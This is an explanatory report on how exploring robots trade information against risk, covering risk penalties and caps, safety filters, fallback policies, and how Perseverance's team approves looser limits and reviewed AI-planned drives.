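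Each run has 40 deployments. When the robot fails, it makes no more observations on that path, but the map keeps its earlier observations, and the next deployment starts from the base.

The planner calculates the risk of a path from its current map:

R = 1 − product of (1 − b × ℓ) for all cells on the path

Here b is the believed probability that a cell contains a hazard, and ℓ is the chance that the hazard destroys the robot. For eight cells with b at 10 percent and ℓ at 70 percent, the risk is 1 − 0.93⁸, or 44 percent.

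Their new rule scores a path as B − η × w(R). B is a modified measure of information, η is the charge, and w distorts the probability of failure in a way that economists use to describe how people perceive risk:

w(R) = exp(−(−ln R)^α)

When α is 1, w(R) equals R, so the rule penalizes risk at its actual probability. When α is 0.8, the rule treats a 2 percent risk as 5.1 percent and a 0.5 percent risk as 2.2 percent. In the three-path example, if the information values stay the same, the rule then selects A instead of B at a penalty of 300. The distortion affects only the planner's choice, while the map and the simulated failures follow the real probabilities.

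They compared this rule with three baselines: one that ignores risk, one that subtracts an ordinary penalty for risk, and one that caps the risk of each path. The results below are averages over the main set of runs. Information is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Rule | Information gained | Robots lost in 40 deployments | Lost to hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore risk | 41.7 | 21.2 | 14.6 |
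| Ordinary charge (η = 2) | 38.9 | 16.2 | 8.0 |
| New rule (α = 0.8, η = 2) | 18.5 | 11.8 | 3.2 |
| 35% cap on each path | 8.2 | 10.0 | 1.3 |

Most of the other losses came from random malfunctions, which no choice of path could prevent. The ordinary charge almost halved the losses to hazards and reduced the information gathered by only 7 percent, or about 0.4 nats for each robot it saved from a hazard. The new rule saved about five more robots than the ordinary charge did, but reduced the information by roughly 4 nats for each one, ten times as much.

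With α at 1, the new rule did almost exactly as well as the ordinary risk penalty. In a second set of runs, with more kinds of terrain, the ordinary penalty again kept most of the information (41.7 nats, against 44.2 when the planner ignored risk) and reduced total losses from 19.9 to 15.2. Srivastava and colleagues found that several versions of their rule, like the ordinary penalty, often offered a trade-off that no other rule beat on both information and risk. The results support penalizing risk more clearly than they support distorting the probabilities.

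The main results are weak evidence on whether weighing risk against what is learned works better than capping it, because they include only one cap, which was severe for this terrain. If a robot estimates that each new cell has a 10 percent chance of containing a hazard, a 35 percent cap lets it enter only five such cells on one path. With a looser cap, the robots would have gained more information, but more of them would have been lost.

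The simulation also replaces every lost robot for free, so the planner that ignored risk could lose about 21 of them and still learn the most. Moldovan and Abbeel simulated only one rover, and of the settings in which it explored, it learned the least when it ignored the risk of getting trapped. A penalty for risk that suits cheap, replaceable robots would be far too low for a rover on Mars.

### The case for a cap

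Owners can set a cap on risk without deciding what a discovery is worth. Ono and Williams argue that this value would often be arbitrary, because it is hard to compare a scientific discovery with the loss of an underwater vehicle. NASA Tech Briefs (2013) also points out that an arbitrary penalty on failure cannot explicitly limit the probability of losing the mission.

A cap is also easier to check. If a planner is supposed to fail at most 1 percent of the time, engineers can run it thousands of times in simulation and count the failures. *Chance-Constrained Inspection Viewpoint Sequencing for On-Orbit Servicing via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports such a test for a spacecraft that inspects another one in orbit. At every cap tested, the spacecraft entered the forbidden zone around its target no more often than the cap allowed. The safety-aware methods covered between 97.8 and 99.2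 percent of the surface that could be inspected, and a tighter cap did not systematically reduce coverage. The geometry gave the spacecraft safe viewpoints to choose from, but a rover facing a single sandy ramp would not have that choice.

The usual reply is that a cap still puts a value on the robot but hides it. In the three-path example, an owner who chooses A over B because of a 1 percent cap acts as if losing the robot were at least as bad as losing 400 units of information. In the simulated Mars landing, the hidden value was 725 metres of driving. Owners could test a proposed cap by calculating the value it implies and asking whether they would accept that value if someone proposed it openly.

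### The case for weighing

With a penalty for risk, a small change in the estimated risk changes a path's score only slightly. The penalty also gives the robot a reason to avoid needless risk on every path, including those a cap would permit. Its size need not be entirely arbitrary. If the robot cannot be replaced, losing it means losing roughly the information it would otherwise have gathered later, which is the same quantity that matters when deciding whether to enter a crater. The penalty should then fall as the mission nears its end, whereas a fixed cap stays the same.

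Weighing risk against what is learned is especially natural when a robot has to approach the hazards it is looking for. In *SAFARI*, Kafkasyali, Toader and colleagues (2026) tested a four-legged robot that searches outdoor areas for potentially dangerous objects. An object both attracts the robot, which must come close to recognise a small one, and repels it, because getting too close could be dangerous. In 11 missions at three sites, the robot covered an average of 98.7 percent of the accessible area and detected objects as small as 15 centimetres.

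*Scout-Rover cooperation* (2026) uses a similar balance on soft ground, where scientific targets attract the planned path and risky terrain repels it. Operators remotely drove a rover along a direct path, where it reached the first target but not the second, and then along the planned path, where it got through. This shows the value of a good risk map, but a planner that capped risk might have chosen the same detour from the same map.

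The main danger of weighing is that a large enough estimated reward can justify almost any risk. With a charge of 200 units, a path with an estimated reward of 200 units and a 90 percent risk scores 20 and beats B, which scores 12. If the planner has overestimated the reward, it accepts a 90 percent risk of losing the robot for little or no gain. Such errors are likely to affect the choice, because a planner that compares hundreds of paths tends to pick one whose reward it has overestimated or whose risk it has underestimated. A cap prevents an overestimated reward from raising the permitted risk, but it does not protect against an underestimated risk.

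### Using both

Ayton, Williams and Camilli (2019), in *Measurement Maximizing Adaptive Sampling with Risk Bounding Functions*, let the cap rise with the expected reward. For example, an owner might permit 0.1 percentage points of risk per unit of information. A 10-unit path could then carry a risk of up to 1 percent, and the 100-unit path, at 1.1 percent, would be well below its cap of 10 percent. In tests with real seabed data and simulated measurements, their planner took dangerous actions only when the reward justified them, and simulations confirmed that it stayed within its limits. But the owner still has to decide how fast the cap should rise, which again means comparing information with the loss of the robot.

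Planners can also separate danger from ordinary costs. *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2026) describes a planner that searches for the path that reduces uncertainty most, subject to a safety limit and a separate budget for the extra cost of exploring. A valuable detour can use up the budget without loosening the safety limit. But the budget applies to the predicted cost, and the actual cost may be higher.

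For a robot that cannot be replaced, the most defensible approach is probably to combine a penalty for risk with a fixed ceiling on it. The penalty discourages risks that bring little information, and the ceiling limits the damage if the planner overestimates a reward. With a penalty of 30 units and a ceiling of 5 percent, the robot in the three-path example would choose B, because the ceiling rules out C. It would take the 100-unit path at 1.1 percent if that path were available.

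## What should the robot do when no action passes the safety check?

Any safety limit, including a ceiling on risk, can rule out every path a robot has found. The robot then usually stops and waits for people to decide, as Perseverance did each time AutoNav found no path. Stopping suits a rover on firm ground, but it can be the most dangerous choice for a robot that is drifting, flying or braking into orbit. Engineers can make these situations rarer by adding up margins more carefully and by slowing the robot as it nears a limit. They can also give it a tested policy to switch to when its preferred action fails the check.

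### When stopping is safe

A rover that stops is usually about as safe as it was a moment before. The ground already supports it, its wheels can't dig in any further, and the operators have time to study the images. Stopping typically delays it by a sol or two.

Stopping to wait for instructions works only if the robot stays where it is and has enough power to wait. An underwater vehicle that switches off its motor in a current of 0.2 metres per second drifts 720 metres in an hour, perhaps under ice it has not mapped. A solar-powered rover with 300 watt-hours left and heaters that draw 20 watts runs out of power after 15 hours, but a night near the Moon's equator lasts about two weeks. A helicopter such as Ingenuity cannot pause a landing to wait for instructions.

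Stopping also takes distance. A drone flying at 5 metres per second that can slow down by 1 metre per second each second needs 12.5 metres to stop. Once it is 10 metres from a wall it is flying towards at that speed, braking can no longer prevent a crash. The safety check has to reject the earlier command that would bring the drone into this position. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls it restrictive to assume, as one earlier method does, that a robot can make an emergency stop in any state.

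### Safe mode and its exceptions

Spacecraft stop by entering safe mode. Perseverance did so on 30 October 2026, after a fault in the radio that sends its data to orbiters. Discover Magazine's *Science on Mars Paused as NASA Investigates Mysterious Issue* (2026) reports that the main computer missed 25 consecutive regular signals from the radio over about 100 seconds, then turned on the backup radio and put the rover in safe mode. The team brought the rover out of safe mode but found that the backup was transmitting at about half the expected power, and suspended science while it investigated. The rover had finished its day's work and could still reach Earth directly at a lower data rate, so waiting did little harm beyond the delay.

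In July 2015 the New Horizons spacecraft entered safe mode ten days before it was due to fly past Pluto. *New Horizons recovers from overload, is on track for Pluto flyby* (Science News, 2015) explains that its computer overloaded because it was compressing data while receiving the commands for the flyby. *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event* (Lakdawalla, 2015) reports that the spacecraft switched to its backup computer, stopped its observations and radioed Earth for help. NASA found a timing flaw in the command sequence but no fault in the hardware or software.

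The stop disrupted nearly three days of New Horizons' observations. Alan Stern, the mission's principal investigator, put the loss at far less than 1 percent of the mission's science, because the spacecraft was still more than 10 million kilometres from Pluto. During the flyby, the same response could have prevented it from taking the closest images, and it could not turn round to try again. The team had therefore disabled safe mode for the encounter phase. The Space Review reports that if something went wrong then, the spacecraft would switch computers and signal for help but keep carrying out its commands. Continuing after a real fault might have damaged the spacecraft, but the team had good reason to accept that risk because most of what they could still learn about Pluto depended on those few days.

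An interruption at a critical moment can leave a maneuver incomplete. On 21 November 2026, BepiColombo, a European-Japanese mission to Mercury, began a 37-minute engine burn to settle into a stable orbit. A software problem ended the burn early, and controllers found the spacecraft in safe mode when contact resumed, according to ESA's *BepiColombo safely in Mercury orbit despite unexpected challenge*. The burn had achieved about 77 percent of the planned change in speed.

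The shorter burn was enough because the spacecraft had arrived slowly. Clubic's *BepiColombo a écourté son freinage mais orbite autour de Mercure* explains that Mercury's gravity would have held it temporarily, for several orbits, even without the burn. BepiColombo now circles the planet every 75 hours instead of the planned 58, and engineers have recalculated the remaining burns without adding any. A spacecraft that arrived faster and needed the full burn would have flown past the planet.

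Two months earlier, BepiColombo had entered safe mode after dropping the module that carried it to Mercury. ESA's *BepiColombo begins Mercury arrival with MTM separation success* describes how the spacecraft adjusted its orientation, reconfigured itself and reported to Earth. No burn was under way, so the pause did no harm. Engineers can set a separate fault response for each mission phase, but they have to decide in advance which phases cannot be interrupted.

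The protective software can itself fail. In November 2026, Starfish Space lost contact with its Otter spacecraft. *Starfish Space loses contact with its Otter spacecraft, ending satellite inspection mission* (Boyle, 2026) attributes the loss to a glitch in the fault protection system.

### How margins close a passage

Many stops happen because the planner finds no permitted path. Suppose a robot 1.2 metres wide comes to a passage 3 metres wide. If it must keep 1 metre free on each side, it needs 1.2 + 2 × 1 = 3.2 metres, so it stops and can't reach anything beyond the passage. In the middle of the passage it would have 0.9 metres free on each side, only 10 centimetres less than required. If the required margin were 0.8 metres, the robot would need 2.8 metres and could drive through.

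A margin of 1 metre may be the sum of several smaller ones, such as 30 centimetres for errors in the robot's position, 30 for errors in the map, 20 for steering errors and 20 for delays in reacting. Adding them up is needlessly cautious if the errors are independent, as is giving every activity in a sol's plan its own time reserve. If each allowance covers the same share of cases, a combined margin of √(30² + 30² + 20² + 20²), or 51 centimetres, gives similar protection. The robot would then need only 2.2 metres.

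Steering and position errors are not always independent, because loose ground can cause both. Engineers should therefore measure them together before reducing the total safety margin. They should also check whether two parts of the software allow for the same danger. If the mapping software has already enlarged every rock by 30 centimetres to cover map errors, the planner does not need to add another 30.

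The robot can also slow down, which reduces the allowances for steering and delay. If halving the speed halves both, their total falls from 40 centimetres to 20, and the whole margin falls from 1 metre to 0.8. The robot can then use the passage even if the engineers still add up the allowances in the most cautious way.

### A filter that slows the robot near a cliff

A safety filter checks each proposed command and replaces those it cannot show to be safe. Many filters use a control barrier function, a quantity h that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its boundary and negative outside. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out the theory. In its simplest form, the filter permits a command only if

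ḣ ≥ −α × h

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive coefficient that engineers choose. The maximum speed at which the robot may approach the boundary falls as it gets closer.

For a robot driving towards a cliff, h can be its distance d from the edge. If it approaches at speed v, the distance shrinks by v every second, so ḣ = −v and the condition becomes v ≤ α × d. If α is 0.1 per second, the robot may drive at up to 1 metre per second when it is 10 metres away. If it always drives at the highest permitted speed, it is 1 metre from the edge after 23 seconds and in theory never reaches it.

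| Distance from the edge | Permitted speed, α = 0.1 per second | Braking needed | Permitted speed, α = 0.5 per second | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 1 m/s | 0.1 m/s² | 5 m/s | 2.5 m/s² |
| 5 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.05 m/s² | 2.5 m/s | 1.25 m/s² |
| 1 m | 0.1 m/s | 0.01 m/s² | 0.5 m/s | 0.25 m/s² |

A low coefficient makes the robot slow down early, which wastes time. A high one lets it drive faster but requires harder braking, because following the speed limit as it approaches the edge takes a deceleration of α² × d. If loose ground limits deceleration to 0.5 metres per second squared, the coefficient at 10 metres from the edge must not exceed √(0.5/10), or about 0.22 per second.

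*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes the same choice for filters that work in discrete steps. At a setting of 1, the filter only checks that the next state is safe, so a robot 10 metres from the edge could drive right up to it in one step. At 0.1, the robot could come no closer than 9 metres in that step.

When a command breaks the condition, the filter replaces it with the closest permitted command. If the planner's command is to drive straight towards the cliff at 0.8 metres per second from 5 metres away, the filter with the lower coefficient reduces the speed to 0.5 metres per second. If the command is to drive along the edge, the distance to the cliff stays the same, so the filter doesn't change it.

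Some earlier methods were much stricter and required that h never decrease anywhere in the safe set, so a robot that started 10 metres from the cliff could never move closer. Ames and colleagues point out that this is more than safety requires. Their condition also brings the robot back if an error carries it over the boundary. If the engineers draw the boundary 2 metres before the edge and the robot slides 1 metre past that boundary, h is −1, and with a coefficient of 0.1 the robot must retreat at 0.1 metres per second or faster.

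The simple condition works only when the command directly controls how fast h changes, as a speed command does here. If the command sets the robot's acceleration instead, engineers need an extended form of the condition, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

### A safe robot that gets nowhere

A filter can keep a robot safe but leave it stuck. Suppose the goal is on the far side of a crater and the planner keeps commanding the robot to drive straight towards it. Near the rim, the filter removes almost all the forward motion, so the robot stops there even though it could have driven around the crater. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies such unwanted resting points, as well as cases in which a filtered robot circles endlessly or keeps moving farther away. The filter only corrects the current command, so a planner has to detect the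 lack of progress and find a detour.

Isaac Asimov's short story "Runaround" (1942) describes a similar deadlock. Two men on Mercury order a robot to fetch selenium from a pool near a hazard, but they give the order casually, so it is weak. The robot was expensive, so its makers had strengthened its drive to protect itself. At a certain distance from the pool, this drive exactly balances the order, and the robot circles there without completing its task or returning. The story illustrates how two settings that each seem sensible can together keep a robot from its work. Asimov's robot differs from one with a safety filter because it weighs danger against its order, while a safety filter always puts the limit first.

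### How uncertainty shrinks the permitted region

The cliff example assumes that the robot moves exactly as commanded. Suppose a robot 3 metres from the edge is commanded to drive 1 metre towards it. On firm ground, it will stop 2 metres from the edge. If its model predicts that on loose ground it could slide anywhere from 1 to 3.5 metres, the filter must refuse the command, because the worst case takes the robot over the edge. The robot has then lost an action that it could have used on firm ground at the same distance from the edge.

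*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) analyses how far a robot can reduce this loss by exploring. For each combination of state and action, the paper's uncertain model lists every state that might follow. The feasible zone contains the combinations after which the robot can stay within its limits indefinitely, whichever listed state it ends up in. The zone therefore shrinks as the lists get longer.

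Their method alternates between two steps. The robot first tries each action in the zone and records its outcome. It then uses these results to rule out some outcomes for other actions, and recalculates the zone from the shorter lists of possible outcomes. The second step relies on an assumed constant L, which limits how much the outcomes of two similar actions can differ, much as SafeMDP limits how quickly safety can change from place to place. The process ends when neither the model nor the zone can improve further.

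Yang and colleagues tested this in a simulation of an object that moves along a line while a controller changes its speed. The true value of L was 1.73.

| Assumed L | Rounds until the process ended | Share of the true feasible zone found |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 1 | 0.84% |

When the assumed value was 10 percent too high, the robot needed two extra rounds. At 16 percent too high, it lost almost the entire zone. Each newly permitted action provides data that can help permit others, so if the first results rule out too little, few new actions pass and expansion stops. The size of the area the robot understood at the start had a similarly abrupt effect. When the researchers halved its radius, the share fell from 100 percent to 0.44.

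On a simulated pendulum, the method found only 52 percent of the true zone, and raising the assumed constant from 3 to 4 reduced this to less than 9 percent. On a simulated vehicle steering around an obstacle, it found 96 percent. Yang and colleagues report no safety violations but did not test the method on hardware. The version they tested also has to go through every combination of state and action, which becomes impractical for complex robots.

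The researchers advise starting with a high value of L and lowering it until the robot can do useful work, but never below the true value. Engineers on a real mission could estimate the true value from recorded data, as the researchers suggest. But when the robot is stuck, the engineers are under pressure to keep lowering the assumed value, and the robot starting to move again is not evidence that the value is still high enough.

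### Falling back on a cautious policy

When the proposed action fails the safety check and the permitted region has stopped growing, the robot can hand control to a backup policy. In SOOPER, an algorithm by Wendl and colleagues, the backup is a cautious policy obtained beforehand from a simulator or earlier data. It does the whole task safely but not very well, while another policy learns to do it better.

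SOOPER sets a limit on the safety penalty points a robot may collect in each run, for example by touching an obstacle. Before each ambitious action, it adds the points so far to a pessimistic forecast of the points the robot would collect by taking that action and then following the cautious policy. If the total reaches the limit, the robot switches to the cautious policy instead.

Suppose the budget is 10 points and the robot has used 4. If the forecast for the next action is 5, the total is 9, so the robot takes the action. If the robot has already used 6 points, the same forecast brings the total to 11, and the cautious policy chooses what to do instead. The robot has to switch while it still has points left because it needs some of them to finish the run safely.

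The ambitious policy practises in a learned simulation, where a run ends as soon as the cautious policy would take over. The ambitious policy then receives only the reward expected from the cautious policy, so it learns to avoid a takeover whenever it can safely earn more. As real runs make the forecasts less uncertain, the cautious policy takes over less often.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every run. The proof requires that the cautious policy is safe in every version of the world the robot considers plausible, and that the real world is one of them. A limit on expected total cost does not rule out a single collision. They leave limits on particular states to future work.

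SOOPER stayed within its budget on five simulated tasks where the robot's movements differed from those in training. Wendl and colleagues also tested it on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres while receiving 60 commands a second. In five repetitions of the training, the car met the safety constraint throughout and ended with roughly twice the reward of the cautious policy. This is good evidence that a fallback need not limit a robot's performance for long. However, SOOPER learns over many separate runs, each from a new starting position. A vehicle under an ice shelf would have to learn without such resets, and the researchers say that how to do this is still an unsolved problem.

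A recovery policy only moves the robot away from danger, after which the normal policy resumes. Yang and colleagues describe Recovery RL, a 2021 method that trains a neural network on existing data to recognise when to switch to the recovery policy. They warn that the method depends heavily on whether the data cover the relevant dangers, which is hard to ensure when data from dangerous situations are scarce. The recovery can also fail, as it did in some of the SafeExplorer tests.

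Engineers have to test any fallback where the robot will use it, because a command that is safe in open water, like Autosub2's abort, can trap a vehicle under ice.

### Caution where the checker is unsure

Some robots learn the safety check itself. They train a neural network, called a safety critic, to predict the chance that an action will eventually lead to failure. If the critic underestimates that chance, the robot takes dangerous actions. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) therefore trains the critic to overestimate it. But if the critic's estimates rise for almost every action, safe and dangerous actions start to look alike, and the robot has little to learn from.

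Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, instead raise the estimates mainly where the critic is uncertain, and twice as strongly if the predicted cost is also above average. Their method then corrects the most uncertain estimates using similar cases that the critic can judge confidently. They compared it in simulation with an agent that ignored safety and with the conservative critic:

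| Simulated task | Measure | Safety ignored | Conservative critic | Caution varies with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals among hazards (CarGoal2) | Safety cost | 5.36 | 5.28 | 5.05 |
| | Reward | 8.74 | 8.65 | 8.84 |
| Press buttons among hazards (CarButton1) | Safety cost | 9.50 | 5.57 | 6.01 |
| | Reward | 6.20 | 5.48 | 6.38 |
| Run within a speed limit (HalfCheetah) | Safety cost | 21.82 | 2.71 | 0.20 |
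| | Reward | 5.71 | 4.13 | 3.76 |

Bethell and colleagues highlight a nearly 40 percent reduction in safety cost on the button task, but that is relative to the agent that ignored safety. Compared with the conservative critic, the new method earned 16 percent more reward and had an 8 percent higher safety cost. On the running task, it was safer than the conservative critic but earned less reward. Results varied widely between runs, so the small differences on the first two tasks may be due to chance.

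There is stronger evidence that the new method's critic predicts hazards more accurately. On the goal task, Bethell and colleagues compared each critic's map of predicted costs with the real hazards. The error in how the cost changed from place to place was 0.10 with the new method and 1.95 with the conservative critic. A more accurate map shows which direction is safer, so the robot is less likely to treat all the ground around it as forbidden.

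The robot still ran into hazards while learning with each of the critics, and the researchers did not test the new method on hardware. A rover team could use such a critic to train a policy in simulation before launch. On Mars, where one such mistake could end the mission, the rover would need a separate filter or a tested fallback as well as the critic.

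## Who may loosen a limit, and on what evidence?

Somebody has to approve a new fallback or a looser limit before a rover can use it. On Perseverance, engineers can change a limit for all later work once the people responsible for that hardware or software accept their tests. The operations team can also keep the limit and accept a known risk for a single target or drive. During the sol, the rover adjusts its own schedule and path, but only within bounds that people have set.

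### A force limit on the arm

Perseverance folds its arm against supports on its body before each drive. A sensor measures the force on the arm, and the software stops the arm if the force exceeds a limit. On sol 279 (2 December 2021), the arm stopped while unfolding because the sideways force exceeded the limit by 1 newton. Maimone and colleagues give the sensor's permitted error as 65 newtons, so an excess of 1 newton was weak evidence of danger.

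Engineers found that the force during the arm's folding and unfolding varies with the rover's tilt and temperature, and that the limit left too little margin for this variation. They raised the limit to the highest load the arm is designed to bear in every pose it takes while moving freely.

Similar faults followed on sols 1235 and 1289, in August and October 2024, when the rover was probably steeply tilted and cold. The arm team then wrote separate limits for folding and unfolding. A limit that applies to every pose has to be low enough for the weakest one. Suppose an arm can bear 200 newtons when stretched out and 300 when folded. A general limit of 200 would stop the folded arm at 230, a force it can safely bear. A separate limit of 280 for the folded arm would let it continue and leave a margin of 20.

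The team set the new limits so that every part of the arm stays within its structural strength. It also used measurements from sols 17 to 1289 to fit a model that predicts the load from the rover's tilt and the arm's temperature. Maimone and colleagues report that the worst combination of tilt and temperature could still cause a false stop, but that such stops are now much less likely.

The structural analysis is the evidence that the new limits are safe. The model only shows that they are loose enough to be useful. If the team had set a limit just above the highest load the model predicted, without checking the structure, the arm would rarely have stopped but might have had no protection.

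### New driving software with features switched off

The driving software that Perseverance has used since August 2025 needed more formal approval. At JPL, each team tests its part of a new release, and a group of approvers then decides at a review whether to accept it. Engineers needed the rover's full-scale twin on Earth to test the driving changes, but when testing began on 6 November 2024, they had already removed several of the twin's wheel and steering motors for another test.

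Perseverance's designers planned for 20 kilometres of driving and tested the motors to 40. The rover was on course to exceed that, and NASA wanted it to last more than another decade to support the return of its samples. Engineers therefore ran motors through the equivalent of 150 kilometres and raised the rover's qualified driving limit to 100. The tests now cover 1.5 times the planned distance instead of twice.

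The twin returned to use in March 2025 with its middle wheels rolling freely, because their motors were still missing. JPL postponed the review from 5 May to 17 June, but the driving team still could not finish its tests. The project then approved a compromise in which the team had to finish testing only the changes it could not switch off. The other new features went to Mars disabled, and engineers could enable each one with a setting once they had tested it.

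Maimone and colleagues call this arrangement unusual but reasonable. It kept the release on schedule without letting the rover use untested features, provided that a disabled feature really has no effect. However, the rover got no benefit from those features. Some of the tests were still unfinished at the end of 2025, partly because the team was short-staffed.

### Why Perseverance gets fewer patches

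A hot patch fixes a small software problem without a full new release. Curiosity received 13 in its first ten years, or one every 9.2 months. Perseverance has received two, or one every 30 months. Maimone and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the software team and project managers being more cautious, because the mission required Perseverance to still be working when a future lander came for its samples. Perseverance still has no formal procedure for hot patches, although two of these researchers had helped develop Curiosity's.

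The two rates are an imperfect measure of caution. Perseverance's engineers can replace the whole driving component without changing the rest of the software, and they make many adjustments through settings alone. The newer rover may also have had fewer flaws to fix.

Leaving software unchanged can be riskier than patching it, since a patch can remove a risk as well as add one. At the end of 2025, the rover was still operating with a subtle error in how it tracks the movement of some motors. Engineers had a patch ready and expected to send it in early 2026.

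### Two rocks worth a risk

Sometimes the team keeps a limit or guideline and accepts the risk of a stop for one target, as planners did when they relaxed a slip check for the drive on sol 1347. Two attempts to grind rocks in 2025 show how the team makes this choice.

When Perseverance grinds a patch of rock for its instruments, it presses two stabilizers on its drill against the rock. If they slip, the pressing force drops, the drill or arm crosses a force limit, and the work stops. Recovery often takes one or more sols (Martian days), but a slip rarely threatens the hardware. Operators therefore assess the risk of a fault separately from the risk of damage to the rover.

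*Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) lists the mission's priorities in the same order: "don't break the spacecraft", don't send it into safe mode, and only then do as much as possible.

On sol 1456 (24 March 2025), the target was an uneven rock called Great Mountain. Operators saw that the height differences under the drill exceeded their placement guidelines, but the team accepted the risk of a slip because the scientists were very interested in the rock. Soon after drilling began, the stabilizers slipped and lost 104 newtons of pressing force, and the rover made no patch.

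On sol 1565 (14 July 2025), the scientists wanted to grind a small rock called Drakes Point. Its size and shape made it likely to rotate when the drill pressed on it. The operators discussed whether this could damage the hardware and concluded that the only risk was a fault. During drilling, the rock crept across the ground until the loss of force stopped the arm. By then the drill had ground a partial patch deep enough for the instruments to use.

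The results alone do not show that Drakes Point was the better decision. A team can weigh the risk of a halt against the value of one target. If a halt loses two sols and the scientists value a patch at six sols of work, the attempt is worthwhile when its chance of success is above one in four. Both attempts may have met that standard.

Damage to the drill would affect every later sample, so it makes sense that the robotic operations team, and not the scientists who wanted the rock, judged whether the hardware was at risk. According to Maimone and colleagues, the project gave the teams that deal with changing terrain some independence and a voice at its highest levels.

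This approach is risky because it depends on classifying the risk correctly, often while others are pressing for an attempt. Written exceptions make such judgements easier to check later. When Perseverance landed, it had about 800 flight rules, and software could check only about 60 of them. Operators can request a waiver from a rule, and the mission tracks these requests. If a team often waives the same rule without harm, the rule may be too strict.

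### Testing a planner that makes its own choices

Perseverance's On Board Planner has standing permission to reschedule activities within bounds set by people. Earlier rovers did not have this permission. Engineers proposed an onboard scheduler for Spirit and Opportunity in 2007, but it was not approved. Curiosity's developers considered one but did not adopt it.

Parjan and Gaines describe how the team tested the planner's first release. The team wrote down what the software had to do in 154 requirements and grouped the tests into 32 "verification activities". The team used four test systems:

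| Test system | Planner software | Other rover software | Rover computer | Battery, heating, motors and instruments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plansim | Real | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated |
| Workstation Testset | Real | Real | Simulated | Simulated |
| Mission System Testbed | Real | Real | Real | Simulated |
| Test rover | Real | Real | Real | Real |

Engineers ran most of the formal tests on the second system, which is several times faster than real time, and used the slower systems when they needed the real computer or hardware. They found and resolved 57 anomalies, some by correcting the software and others by giving operators a new rule to follow. Many of the most serious anomalies were in heating.

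Reich and Chien (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars*, give slightly different totals: 35 verification activities, 182 test cases and 139 requirements or guidance items passed. By either count, the tests covered only a tiny fraction of what could happen on Mars. Even if each of the planner's roughly 16 revisions a sol had only two possible outcomes, the sol could unfold in 2^16, or 65,536, ways. Activities can also end early, run late or fail, and temperatures and battery charge vary.

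The team dropped a formal Monte Carlo campaign because they had about 500 sols of real plans and measurements from Mars to use instead. Reich and Chien acknowledge that the random tests would have been critical if the planner had been in control from landing. Real plans are good evidence about ordinary sols, but rare combinations of failures may not occur in 500 sols.

The daily checks have the same gap. Hazelrig and colleagues explain that the team first considered simulating every way a sol might go and preventing the bad ones before sending a plan, but settled for simulating the most likely course and reacting to problems that actually occur. The team considers this sufficient because time windows and dependencies rule out most possible schedules, and because separate fault responses protect the rover if the planner makes a mistake.

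Because tests on Earth could not settle the matter, the team handed over control in stages. It ran activities on the test rover in July and November 2022, three short trials on Mars between May and July 2023, and a full rehearsal on the test rover in August. The team also agreed in advance on reasons to go back to the old system, such as planning shifts that stayed too long. The threshold for heating was very low, and the team would probably switch back "if thermal even so much as looks at us weirdly".

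By February 2025 the team had recorded six incidents with the planner on Mars, roughly one every 70 sols. This record is better evidence of reliability than the number of requirements passed, because it comes from the conditions in which the rover works. But it covers only operation within the bounds people chose, so it would not show that the planner could safely work with a lower minimum charge.

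### A rover that corrects its own position

In February 2026, after a 159-metre drive on sol 1762, Perseverance corrected its position itself by matching its images with an orbital map. Such a correction can reopen routes without anyone changing a slope limit.

The calculation runs on a processor that once served the helicopter Ingenuity. Its memory has at least 46 unreliable bits, so the rover repeats the calculation and compares the results. Engineers at first required two identical answers but later loosened the rule to allow a difference of up to 10 centimetres, in case more bits go bad. On sol 1762 the first attempt failed because of a memory error, but the next two agreed exactly and the rover accepted the new position.

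This rule protects well against random memory errors, but it would not catch a mistake in the map itself, because both calculations would contain it.

### Two drives planned with an AI model

The Perseverance drives of December 2025 tested whether an AI model could do part of the planners' work. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude analysed orbital images and slope data, identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path with waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that Claude built the route from ten-metre segments, reviewed and revised it, and wrote the commands in the language rover planners use.

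Engineers then ran the commands through a "digital twin", which JPL describes as a virtual replica of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending anything to Mars. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. NASA's image of the second drive shows seven waypoints and an actual track very close to the planned one.

JPL writes that the AI created the route without input from human route planners. Anthropic claims less, although it has an interest in making its model look capable. It reports that the rover drivers reviewed the plans and made minor changes. In one narrow corridor, ground-level images that Claude had not seen showed the sand ripples on both sides more clearly, and the drivers divided the route more finely there.

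AutoNav still drove the rover between waypoints. JPL's animation of the second drive shows the rover comparing possible paths on its own height map. Claude therefore chose where the rover should go but did not change any limit. If Claude had placed a waypoint behind a boulder, AutoNav would probably have gone around the boulder or stopped. A waypoint in soft sand would have been more dangerous, because AutoNav's height map does not show soft sand.

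The two drives show that the model can write commands that the rover accepts, and that it can plan a route that experienced drivers hardly need to change. Two drives are far too few to show how often it would make a serious mistake. Even if 77 percent of such drives failed, there would be about a 5 percent chance that both succeeded. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 fail, JPL would need about 300 drives without a failure. JPL could get some of this evidence safely by having the model plan routes for past drives it has not seen, then asking drivers to review its plans alongside human ones without knowing which is which.

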